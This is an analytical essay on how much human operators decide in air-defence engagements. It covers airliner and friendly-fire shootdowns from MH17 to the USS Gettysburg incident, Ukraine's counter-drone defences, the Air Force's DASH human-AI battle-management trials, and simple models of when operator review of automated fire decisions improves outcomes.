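Airliner shootdowns are a much harder test of both views. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard. The Dutch Safety Board identified the missile as a Buk. Criminal investigators from five countries traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade and the launch site to a field held by Russian-backed separatists.

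A Buk unit normally has a separate search radar and a command vehicle, but this launcher appears to have worked alone. Its own radar could track an aircraft and guide a missile, though it gave the crew only a narrow view of the sky. Its IFF equipment could recognise friendly military aircraft. A civilian transponder cannot reply to a military query, so the crew would have received no response from either an airliner or an enemy transport.

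Lack of time was probably not the main difficulty. An airliner at cruising speed covers about 15 km a minute. If the crew picked it up at 60 km and had to fire before it came within 20 km, they had more than two and a half minutes. The radar track also gave them evidence against an attack. Soon after the crash, a social media page linked to the separatist commander Igor Girkin announced that the separatists had shot down an An-26 military transport. The An-26 cannot fly much above 25,000 feet, and the Boeing was at 33,000. Some 160 airliners crossed eastern Ukraine that day before the authorities closed the airspace.

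In 2022 a Dutch court convicted Girkin and two other men, in their absence, for their part in bringing in and using the launcher. The court thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. Nobody has publicly established who the crew were, so it remains uncertain what they saw and what orders they had.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

The second crew belonged to a regular armed force with a chain of command. Early on 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq and waited for the Americans to strike back, but left Tehran's main airport open. A few hours later the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1, a short-range missile system, fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off for Kyiv. All 176 people aboard died.

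Iran's accident investigators reported in March 2021 that the Tor's crew had moved it without realigning it with north, so its headings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be flying towards Tehran from another direction. By their account, the operator reported the target, but the message never reached the command centre. The rules required the operator to hold fire if no answer came, but the operator fired anyway, and fired again about half a minute later.

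A Canadian government team reviewed the case because many of the passengers were Canadian citizens or residents. It criticised Iran for giving little evidence for its account and for leaving the airspace open. It found nothing to suggest that Iran had planned the attack, and thought the operator had probably acted alone and by mistake.

In both cases a person chose the target and decided to fire, and the operators had too much left to them, so neither case fits the part of Bode and Watts's thesis in which automation slowly takes the decision away. But both cases support the three conditions well, especially the need to know the situation outside, since the Tor's operator had a false picture of it and the Buk's crew had a very incomplete one.

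The opposing view is weaker. An abort button was useless to people who were sure of their target, and the Tor's operator did not reconsider even between the first and second missiles. Iran's strict rule against firing without permission existed only as an order. A lock that kept the launcher from firing until the command centre released it would have saved Flight 752, but at the risk of leaving the Tor unable to fire at a real cruise missile when communications failed. Ramos's description of the sky as predictable also needs qualifying, because both airliners were flying routes that civilian controllers knew about.

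Both were also broadcasting their identity and height in an unencrypted signal that hobbyists can pick up with a cheap receiver. An enemy could imitate that signal, so a crew could not treat it as proof, but it would have given them a reason to wait.

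## Since 2022: drone and missile salvos and AI in the command post

Ukrainian crews may have to judge hundreds of objects in one night, whereas the crews that destroyed Flights 17 and 752 each had a single aircraft to judge. Since the autumn of 2022, Russia has attacked Ukraine with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed propeller drone that flies at about 180 km per hour and explodes on impact. Russia usually sends Shaheds with cheap decoys, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Overnight into 7 September 2025, it launched more than 800 drones and decoys and 13 missiles.

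### Cheap drones and the time for each shot

A lone Shahed leaves plenty of time. Suppose a radar picks it up at 20 km, it flies at 0.05 km per second, and a missile averaging 1 km per second has to meet it at least 5 km away. By the formula used earlier for bombers and sea-skimming missiles, the crew has

(20 − 5)/0.05 − 5/1 = 295 seconds,

or nearly five minutes. But if thirty Shaheds arrive together, one operator has less than ten seconds for each. If a ballistic missile then appears and takes up 40 seconds, the operator has to neglect four of the drones. Slow targets used to be the ones that gave people time to think, and large numbers remove that advantage.

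Defenders can also run out of interceptors. The firing rule from the start of this history ignored the value of the shot itself. Let *C* be the loss from not having that interceptor later. If the shot always works, a crew should fire when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*F* + *C*.

With no friendly aircraft nearby, *F* is zero and the condition becomes *p* > *C*/*L*. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. If a Shahed would do $1 million of damage, *C*/*L* is 4. A probability can't exceed 1, so the crew should save the missile even when they are certain of the target. A $3,000 interceptor drone is worth launching at anything with more than a 0.3% chance of being a real weapon, so its crew hardly needs to tell Shaheds from decoys. In practice, commanders also have to consider lives, and *C* rises as interceptor stocks fall.

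Michael Hiatt told an Air Force conference in September 2026 that the officer running the battle worries less about the price of a shot than about how many shots are left (Barrett 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). Hiatt is the technology chief of Epirus, which makes microwave weapons for use against drones.

### Who decides what over Ukraine

Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights on the first day of the invasion, so its air defence crews do not risk shooting down airliners there. They still have to avoid hitting Ukrainian fighters, helicopters and drones.

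Radars often miss a drone that flies low, so Ukraine has put thousands of microphones on masts to pick up the sound of the engines. Civilians can also report a drone by pointing a phone at it and pressing a button, much as the Observer Corps reported aircraft in 1940. Software combines these reports into tracks that crews in the field can follow on tablets.

Officers in command posts check the tracks and divide the targets among their weapons. They try to keep Patriot for ballistic missiles, which few of their other systems can stop. Medium-range systems such as the Norwegian-American NASAMS and the German IRIS-T handle many of the cruise missiles, and guns, jammers, helicopters and interceptor drones handle most of the Shaheds. Ukraine does not publish its rules of engagement or say when its Patriot crews use automatic mode. Those crews have as little time as crews had against Scuds in 1991,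 so they can hardly deliberate over each ballistic missile.

The guns range from entirely manual to nearly automatic. Some mobile crews aim heavy machine guns from pickup trucks by eye or through a thermal sight. On the Gepard, a German armoured vehicle from the 1970s, radar and a computer aim two cannon and a crew member fires them. Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian turret made public in 2025, detects and tracks drones and calculates where to aim its machine gun. Its promoters stress how little human involvement it needs, but that doesn't show who authorises each burst. A turret could reasonably fire by itself at anything with a Shahed's speed and size if the airspace was closed and no friendly aircraft were expected.

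An interceptor drone needs more of a person's time. A command post or radar crew directs the pilot to the target, and the pilot flies the drone using its camera. In some models, the pilot then selects the target on the screen and software steers the last few hundred metres. This helps when jamming cuts the radio link or the picture lags. If the two drones approach head-on at a combined 130 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second means the target is 13 metres closer than it appears on the screen.

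For these drones, the shortage is of pilots more than of decisions. If *N* Shaheds arrive each hour, each attempt takes *m* minutes and a fraction *q* of attempts succeed, the defenders need about

*Nm*/(60*q*)

pilots. For 100 Shaheds an hour, ten minutes per attempt and a success rate of one half, that is 33 pilots. Automatic steering reduces this number by raising *q*. It could reduce it much further if one person could send out several interceptors at once, but that person would then be supervising the drones instead of flying them.

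Ukraine's defences may also have hit a friendly aircraft. On 26 August 2024 an F-16 crashed during a large Russian attack, killing its pilot, Oleksii Mes. A Ukrainian member of parliament said that a Patriot had shot it down, but the air force did not confirm this.

### Ships in the Red Sea

In late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea with drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. By December 2024 they had tried to hit US Navy forces more than 200 times.

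On a ship with Aegis, the computers supply the tracks and sailors at several consoles identify them. The captain, or an officer acting for the captain, authorises fire unless the crew has activated a rule for automatic fire. Phalanx remains the last resort. On 30 January 2024, a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. At 0.3 km per second, it was about six seconds from impact.

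In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles at an unidentified drone, which was an American Reaper. The drone was slow enough to give the crew time to check. According to the German defence ministry, they asked allied forces before firing whether the drone was theirs, and nobody claimed it. Both missiles malfunctioned and fell into the sea.

### USS *Gettysburg*

The most thoroughly documented mistake of these years happened in the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time. The Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which directed air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18s and narrowly missed another. The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later.

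The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Its crew took no part in planning that evening's strike on Yemen. The strike aircraft left at about 17:00. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. The Houthis hit back sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors to object. These details come from Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, which follows the investigation minute by minute.

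The cruiser's IFF equipment had also been failing for weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were flying back, and that the new watch did not know about the fault. The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble too. Observers on the *Gettysburg* believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, and the crew tagged two of the returning jets as "unknown".

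That belief probably did more harm than the faulty IFF. If a crew thinks no friendly aircraft are in the air, *p* is close to 1 for anything flying towards the ship, whether or not it answers a query. The crew took the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

At 23:25 GMT the *Gettysburg* fired at the first jet, a tanker about to land on the carrier. Its two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The cruiser fired a second missile at the jet behind. That jet's pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind and fell into the sea. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

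On the carrier, a military lawyer noticed at 23:25 that the display showed a friendly track where the supposed missile was. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Both launches came within about a minute, so only a very fast order could have prevented the second. According to the investigators, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. People on the cruiser missed or ignored other calls to cease fire.

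Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". They also found that Hodges had lost his grasp of the situation and that the crew could not help him regain it. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group as causes. Officers told TWZ that other ships had the same IFF problem and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

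It is hard to say whether Aegis would have done better without human operators. The *Vincennes*'s computer had recorded the airliner's height correctly, but the *Gettysburg*'s computers were missing some of the data that would have identified the jets. A low aircraft that does not answer and is flying towards the ships could easily satisfy an automatic firing rule written for cruise missiles. The case also weakens the argument that having sailors identify each track protects the Navy from mistakes like Patriot's in 2003, because the *Gettysburg* had those sailors but nobody had told them that the equipment was broken.

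### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

Three days later, on 25 December 2024, Russian air defences hit an Azerbaijani airliner flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. The crew flew the damaged Embraer 190 across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard.

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025) reports two impacts in quick succession at 05:13 GMT, shortly before the Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft was due to land. The pilot first suspected a bird strike, according to Meduza's *Kazakhstan releases preliminary report on Azerbaijan Airlines plane crash* (2025). The Kazakh investigators recommended that airlines assess the risk of flying where GPS signals disappear, as they often do near air defences that jam drones.

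In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces had been tracking three Ukrainian drones that night, that the air defence system had malfunctioned, and that two missiles had exploded perhaps ten metres from the airliner. Kazakhstan's interim report followed in December. According to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*, the investigators presumed that pieces of a warhead had caused the damage but could not establish where the warhead came from.

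In April 2026 Russia and Azerbaijan settled the matter, including compensation. Their *Joint Statement* (Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system". That phrase could describe a computer firing by itself, an accidental launch or a crew deliberately firing at the wrong target. MCAC's *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243* (2025) describes an unverified anonymous letter and unverified recordings, published by an Azerbaijani news site, that point to an order to fire and to poor communications equipment. Azerbaijan also dropped its demand that Russia punish those responsible, as JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences* reports, so a trial is unlikely to establish who or what caused the launch.

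On 1 May 2026 the Kazakh investigation was still open, according to Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026). Until it is known who or what fired, this case can't be used as evidence for or against human operators. Closing the airspace during the drone attack would have saved the aircraft whether a person or a machine fired. In September 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky warned airlines that Ukrainian drone attacks were making Russian airspace completely dangerous, according to Heute's *Wird komplett gefährlich* (2026).

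### Later mistakes, in Denmark and the Gulf

Fear of drones can lead to such mistakes far from any war. On 28 September 2025, after a series of unexplained drone sightings in Denmark, soldiers at the Borris firing range fired 43 shots at what they took for a drone. sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) describes a text message, found by the broadcaster TV2, suggesting that the target was a passenger plane. The Danish military maintains that it was a drone.

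The worst recent case of fratricide in the air was the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested a missile battery on the ground. But soon afterwards TWZ relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot down all three, and noted that the damage to one of the jets was consistent with this. Central Command had not confirmed the report when AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* appeared.

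In June three Iranian pilots said on state television that they had caused the confusion by flying two F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack an American base (Binnie 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). Iran has an interest in telling this story, but if it is true, the Kuwaiti pilot had good reason to expect hostile jets.

The F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December was also shot down by another fighter during a response to Iranian drones and missiles, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *CENTCOM confirms American F-16 that crashed near Strait of Hormuz was downed* (2026). Its pilot survived. The Pentagon now calls such events "Incorrect Targeting" instead of friendly fire, according to Abraham.

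If the reports about Kuwait are right, human pilots shot down all four American fighters. Nobody has published the number of correct decisions to compare with the errors, so the shootdowns don't show that people make mistakes more often than automatic systems.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force tested people against AI on some of these decisions in its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), held in Las Vegas in 2025. The sprints covered battle management, which means deciding which aircraft and weapons to send against which targets. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first sprint, in April, when operators and software developers spent two weeks building prototype tools together.

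DASH 2, in July, tested software for matching weapons to targets already identified. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* adds that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, roughly 300 per problem. These solutions were about as accurate as people's. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives a more cautious account because some of the AI's output was wrong.

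DASH 3, in September, required complete plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the results.

| DASH 3 | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Share workable | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The gap is large, but the comparison is biased towards the AI. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains that 97% was the best score among several tools, and that Air Force training does not usually cover the kind of scenario the planners had to solve. The best of several scores also tends to be partly luck. If five tools each produce workable plans 80% of the time, and the testers score 20 plans from each, the best tool will score about 90% on average.

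The figures are percentages, given without the number of people or plans. If the planners' 48% meant 12 workable plans out of 25, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 67%. A gap of 49 points is probably too large to be explained by a sample that small, so I think the tools were better at this task. This result agrees with the Cornfield trial of 1958, in which a computer assigned interceptors very well with or without human help.

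Despite the series' name, these figures compare people with AI and do not measure how well the two work together. Whether an operator improves on the AI depends on how good the AI already is. Suppose an operator reviews each plan, catches half of the bad ones and wrongly rejects one good plan in twenty.

| Workable plans from the AI alone | Bad plans stopped, per 100 | Good plans rejected, per 100 | Workable share of approved plans |
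|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 | 3.5 | 82% |
| 90% | 5 | 4.5 | 94% |
| 97% | 1.5 | about 5 | 98% |

The operator is clearly worth having with the weakest tool, but with the best one the operator rejects about three good plans for every bad one stopped. That may still be worthwhile if a bad plan could kill people and the tool can produce another in seconds, but not if a missile will arrive during the review. According to the Test Center, one change to an algorithm in DASH 2 would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. A single software update could therefore make an operator much less useful.

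#### What the simulations leave out

The U.S. Department of War quoted the officer in charge of the test site as saying that the trials took place under conditions resembling real battle management. But in a simulation the designers know what every track is, so anything identified as a target really is one. On the *Gettysburg*, firing a missile at each incoming track was a sound plan for stopping cruise missiles and would have scored well, even though the targets were friendly.

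Designers can simulate a broken IFF set or a failed data link if they think of it, but it is much harder to simulate an enemy who has studied the AI and looks for inputs that fool it, or a crew's fear in its first week under attack. A 2020 trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a similar limit. An AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five in simulated dogfights, but the simulation gave the program its opponent's exact position, which a real radar cannot guarantee.

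DASH also measured the quality of plans, not the outcome of battles. A better trial would give the same ambiguous tracks to a crew, an AI, and a crew with the AI, then compare the outcomes.

### Golden Dome and the Pentagon's request of September 2026

President Trump announced Golden Dome, a planned shield for the United States against missiles of all kinds, in May 2025. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would strike a missile while its engines are still burning. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 60 seconds to confirm the launch, and an interceptor needs 90 seconds to arrive. That leaves

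180 − 60 − 90 = 30 seconds

for permission to fire. In that time, someone or some program also has to rule out a satellite launch, because a rocket carrying a satellite looks much like a missile at first. A President could hardly hear and weigh the evidence in half a minute, so he or she would have to delegate the authority beforehand, as with Safeguard.

In September 2026 the head of Golden Dome and other senior officers saw an important role for AI in speeding up decisions, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026). A faster computer could give a commander more of those 30 seconds to think, or it could make the commander's approval the slowest step, which might then be removed. Directive 3000.09's exemption for local defence would be hard to apply to a shield over a whole country, so an automatic mode would probably need senior review.

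The same month, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for an AI system to identify missile and space threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the software would combine radar, satellite images, live video and intelligence reports. The Pentagon says its existing tools are poor at telling apart objects that fly close together. The system should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. A five-second delay would use up an eighth of the 40 seconds available before launch against the short-range ballistic missile in the first section.

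The software would attach a confidence score to each alert as an estimate of *p* in the firing rule. The score has to be accurate as well as fast. If only 70 of every 100 alerts scored at 90% are real, a crew told to fire above 80% will fire at all 100 when it should hold.

This request concerns identification, which SAGE's designers left to people in 1957 because they thought people were better at it. The Pentagon wants one product that can work with an analyst in the loop, with a person on the loop, or automatically. Commanders could then change the human role without buying new software, as the Army did with Patriot's automatic mode.

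Hiatt expects people to begin in the loop, later only start it, and end up outside it. He sells weapons that would benefit from this change, but shorter warning times already favour it. Two days later, critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI could pick targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

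### Where people sit in December 2026

The table gives the usual human role in each system. Where armed forces keep their settings and orders secret, it gives the role the equipment allows.

| System | Work done mainly by computers | Work left to people | Position of the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian Patriot against ballistic missiles | Tracking, classifying, timing the launch, guidance | Choosing the mode and saving missiles for the worst threats | In the loop in semi-automatic mode, on the loop in automatic; Ukraine does not publish which it uses |
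| Ukrainian mobile gun crews | Combining reports into tracks | Finding the drone, aiming, firing | In the loop |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones | In some models, steering the last few hundred metres | Choosing the target and flying most of the way | In the loop until the software takes over |
| Self-aiming turrets | Finding, following and aiming | Switching on, then approving or supervising fire | In or on the loop, depending on orders |
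| Aegis ships | Detection, tracking, guidance | Identifying tracks, authorising fire, writing the rules for automatic fire | In the loop, or on the loop under an active automatic rule |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Everything from detection to ceasing fire | Deciding when to switch it on | On the loop |
| Iron Dome | Predicting the impact point, planning the interception | Choosing the areas to defend, approving or supervising launches | In or on the loop; public accounts differ |
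| Existing US defence against long-range missiles | Tracking and planning the interception | Authorising fire, under authority from the President | In the loop |
| AI planning tools tested in DASH | Proposing weapons and plans | Choosing a plan and ordering it | In the loop; experimental |
| Golden Dome | Combining data and speeding up decisions, as planned | Delegating authority; the rest is undecided in public | Not yet settled |

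## Why people were kept: the explanations tested against the record

For more than forty years, armed forces have had air defences that can fire without anyone's approval, but they have usually still given an operator some part in the decision. There are seven common explanations for this. Some depend on the operator improving the result, and others would hold even if the operator added nothing. A good explanation should also account for why the same services require approval to fire at some targets and allow automatic fire at others.

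### Ambiguous identity

If operators stay because radar cannot reliably show whose aircraft it has detected, automatic fire should be most common against targets that nobody could mistake for a friend, and on the whole it is. Services allow it against ballistic missiles, sea-skimming missiles and mortar shells, but are much warier of using it against aircraft. When the US Navy extended Phalanx to small boats, it gave operators a camera and a larger role. In 2003, nine of the ten tracks that Patriot engaged as ballistic missiles were in fact ballistic missiles, but the only track it engaged as an anti-radiation missile was a British Tornado.

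The least ambiguous targets are often also the fastest, so a shortage of time would produce much the same pattern. Shahed drones help to separate the two explanations, because they are slow but fairly easy to recognise in Ukraine's closed airspace. Developers there already promote gun turrets that need little human involvement. Ambiguity therefore seems to matter apart from time pressure, although large raids also leave Ukraine's defenders short of time.

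The strongest counterexamples to the view that people were needed to judge ambiguous tracks are the crews who judged them wrongly, as on the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*. Ambiguity is a good reason to keep an operator only if the operator has information that the computer lacks, perhaps from a camera, a telephone call or a list of friendly flights. The crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no such information.

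### The cost of a wrong shot

Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War. OTA's *Who Goes There*, a 1993 congressional report on fratricide, puts friendly fire at 10% or more of total losses in the few historical cases with good data. A mistaken shot can also damage an alliance or make pilots afraid of their own side's missiles.

Commanders have accepted large risks to avoid shooting down friendly aircraft. After Patriot destroyed its second friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without permission, even though one ballistic missile could have killed far more people than the two shootdowns had. Operator approval of each shot matters much less with Iron Dome, because a mistaken launch usually wastes only an interceptor.

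However, the serious consequences of a wrong shot are first of all a reason for a stricter firing rule, which a computer can apply. Patriot's programmers could have narrowed the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, as the RAF's inquiry board wanted, without giving the crew more work. The consequences justify keeping an operator only if the operator catches mistakes that a stricter rule would still allow.

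### Too few attacks to test on

Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in 2003. Even if all nine interceptions succeeded, the true failure rate could have been as high as 28%, because a system that works 72% of the time has about a 5% chance of nine successes in a row (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). Safeguard never faced an attack. Commanders might reasonably keep a person in the loop when a system has such a short combat record.

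Mistakes about friendly aircraft are easier to count. A battery could track passing airliners with its launchers disconnected and record every time it would have fired. If its true error rate were one flight in 100,000, it would have a 5% chance of tracking 300,000 flights without a mistake. That test would take ten months at 1,000 flights a day. It would still provide little evidence about how the battery would treat damaged fighters returning from a battle, which don't fly like airliners.

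Iron Dome is the strongest evidence against this explanation. It has intercepted hundreds of rockets, so a lack of data can hardly explain why its crews remain. Where attacks are rare, the crews are untested as well as the automation.

### Enemies who adapt

An enemy who learns a firing rule can design an attack around it, for example by flying a cruise missile at an airliner's height and speed. People can sometimes adapt quickly to such a change. Echo Battery's commanders faced a different problem in 2003, faulty tracks, but they stopped trusting their display within a day of firing at a US Navy jet. A program with fixed rules would have kept making the same mistake.

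In the Sky Shield exercises, by contrast, operators could do little about jamming. Enemies can deceive people too, as Iranian pilots claim to have done over Kuwait.

Much of the adapting also happens between attacks. An Aegis crew that learns of a new tactic can rewrite its rules for automatic fire before the next patrol. An adaptive enemy is therefore a strong reason to keep people who understand the system close to it, and a weaker reason to have them approve every shot.

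### Who holds the authority to fire

Patriot had both modes from the start, so technology alone cannot explain why the Army first told crews to avoid automatic mode and later made it the default, or why the Air Force still controlled permission to fire long after the 2003 war. The Army and Navy also gave operators different roles in systems with similar settings.

But commanders who guard this authority also delegate it when they have to, as Eisenhower did with nuclear air defence weapons. A commander can decide when and where a weapon is free to fire, then leave the individual shots to a computer. The wish to keep authority explains why a person gives the initial permission, but not why an operator would need to judge each track.

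### Somebody to answer for it

In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that accountability must stay with people as AI speeds up war. They count designing a system as a form of control, along with the power to override it at the moment of firing. On that view, the captain who switches on Phalanx can answer for what it hits. US policy is similar.

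A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues, more sceptically, that a reviewer who cannot check the computer's choice satisfies the policy and gives investigators someone to name as responsible afterwards, but hardly changes what the system does. In that case, the article argues, more of the responsibility should fall on the developers, testers and commanders who decided what the system was allowed to do.

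In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that an operator with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The air defence record only partly supports this argument. The Navy reprimanded the captain of the *Stark* and relieved the captain of the *Gettysburg*, but both had real authority over their ships, so they are poor examples of what Elish describes. The Patriot tactical director in 2003 is a much better example. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, but Central Command disciplined nobody. The Navy did not punish the captain of the *Vincennes* either.

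Elish's argument is about what happens after a failure. Even if operators always took the blame, that would not prove that a service had put them at the console to take it.

### Cheap crews and slow procurement

Staffing one console around the clock takes about five people. At an illustrative $150,000 each per year, that comes to $750,000, less than a fifth of the price of one Patriot interceptor. Automating one of an operator's tasks may save even less, because a ship or battery also needs many of its people for repairs, reloading and guard duty. Ukraine's interceptor drones, by contrast, need so many pilots that developers have a strong reason to automate the steering.

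Slow procurement explains why old equipment stays in use, as SAGE's vacuum-tube computers did until 1983, but it doesn't explain why militaries kept operator approval. Patriot and Aegis already had an automatic setting, so taking the operator out of the loop didn't require buying a new system.

### When a second look pays

Several of these explanations depend on whether the operator's review improves the result. Suppose that a computer has declared a track hostile and is ready to fire. Let *p* be the chance that the track really is hostile, *W* the cost of a wrong shot (*F* in the earlier firing rule) and *L* the cost of a missed attacker. A reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong shots. But the reviewer also wrongly vetoes a share *v* of the real attackers, and the delay lets a further share *d* get through. Review pays when

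(1 − *p*)·*c*·*W* > *p*·(*v* + *d*)·*L*.

The left side is the expected loss avoided when the reviewer stops wrong shots, and the right side is the expected loss from attackers that the computer would have engaged but that get through because of the review. The table shows how many real attackers a reviewer who catches half of the wrong shots can let through before the review does more harm than good.

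| Chance that the track is hostile (*p*) | Limit on *v* + *d* if *W* = *L* | Limit on *v* + *d* if *W* = 10*L* |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | No limit: review always pays |
| 90% | about 6% | about 56% |
| 99% | about 0.5% | about 5% |
| 99.9% | about 0.05% | about 0.5% |

As with the AI planning tools, the better the computer is, the less a reviewer can add. At *p* = 99%, a reviewer who hesitates too long over one attacker in a hundred does more harm than good, unless a wrong shot is about twice as bad as a missed attacker.

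This fits several of the cases. Reviewing each of Safeguard's shots could not have been worthwhile, because *p* was high, *W* was low and *d* would have been close to one for Sprint. The 1984 advice to keep Patriot semi-automatic against aircraft also makes sense, because *p* was lower and *d* was usually small. For Iron Dome, suppose that *p* is 90% and that wasting an interceptor does a twentieth as much harm as a rocket hitting a town. Review is then worthwhile only if it causes the system to miss fewer than about 0.3% of the rockets.

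The Tornado shootdown shows that time and a high *W* are not enough to make review worthwhile. The firing crew had about a minute, and a wrong shot would kill allies. But they had almost no independent information, so *c* was close to zero, and with *c* that low, review is not worthwhile at any value of *W*.

The model also helps to explain why services replace approval with a veto when time is short. If the weapon fires unless somebody objects, *d* falls to zero, but *c* falls too because the operator has less chance to catch a mistake. With five seconds left, most operators would veto nothing, so their supervision would have no effect.

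The model leaves out wrong shots that people start themselves, as on the *Vincennes*, where the crew, not the computer, declared the airliner hostile. It also leaves out attackers that the computer misses and a person notices, so it can understate an operator's value.

Reviewers can also lose sight of a track. Kahn and colleagues, in their comparison of Patriot and Aegis, describe an Aegis setting that automatically removes tracks from the display if they match criteria for false echoes. If the computer misjudges a track and removes it, the operator cannot correct the mistake.

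Another simplification is treating *c* as fixed. People check a machine less carefully when it is nearly always right, so *c* may be well below a half by the time *p* reaches 99%.

The table sets the explanations against the model.

| Explanation | Where it enters the model | Is it a reason for a person to review each shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous identity | Lowers *p* | Yes, if the reviewer has information that the computer lacks |
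| Costly wrong shots | Raises *W* | Yes, if the reviewer catches errors that a stricter rule would not |
| Too few attacks | Leaves *p*, *v* and *d* uncertain | For a while, though the crew is untested too |
| Adaptive enemies | Can lower *p* without warning | Sometimes, but people can change many rules between attacks |
| Guarded authority | Outside it | No, since a commander can authorise a whole period of fire |
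| Answerability | Outside it | Usually not, since whoever switches on the mode can answer for it |
| Cheap crews, slow procurement | Outside it | No, but low savings can leave an ineffective reviewer in place |

Ambiguity, the consequences of mistakes and the time available best explain why operators have more to do in some engagements than in others. Authority, accountability and low savings explain why someone may still be at the console when *c* is close to zero.

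### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Researchers have tried to measure how often people catch a computer's errors, usually by testing students or members of the public. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), 91 college students viewed 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and looked for camouflaged soldiers. Some had an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The rate of over-reliance on the aid was 27%, compared with 13% for under-use, and over-reliance was more common whatever the aid's reliability.

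If these figures are the shares of wrong answers that the students accepted and of right answers that they rejected, *c* is 0.73 and *v* is 0.13. With equal costs and no delay, review pays as long as *p* is below

0.73/(0.73 + 0.13) ≈ 85%.

The students would then have improved on the two weaker aids but made the 90% aid slightly worse.

Research on face recognition has found the same problem when people work with accurate machines. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock, in which people compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system. A highly accurate system made people better at the task, but the pairs still did worse than the system alone, so they were not centaurs by the strict definition. People overturned some of the system's correct decisions and missed some of its errors.

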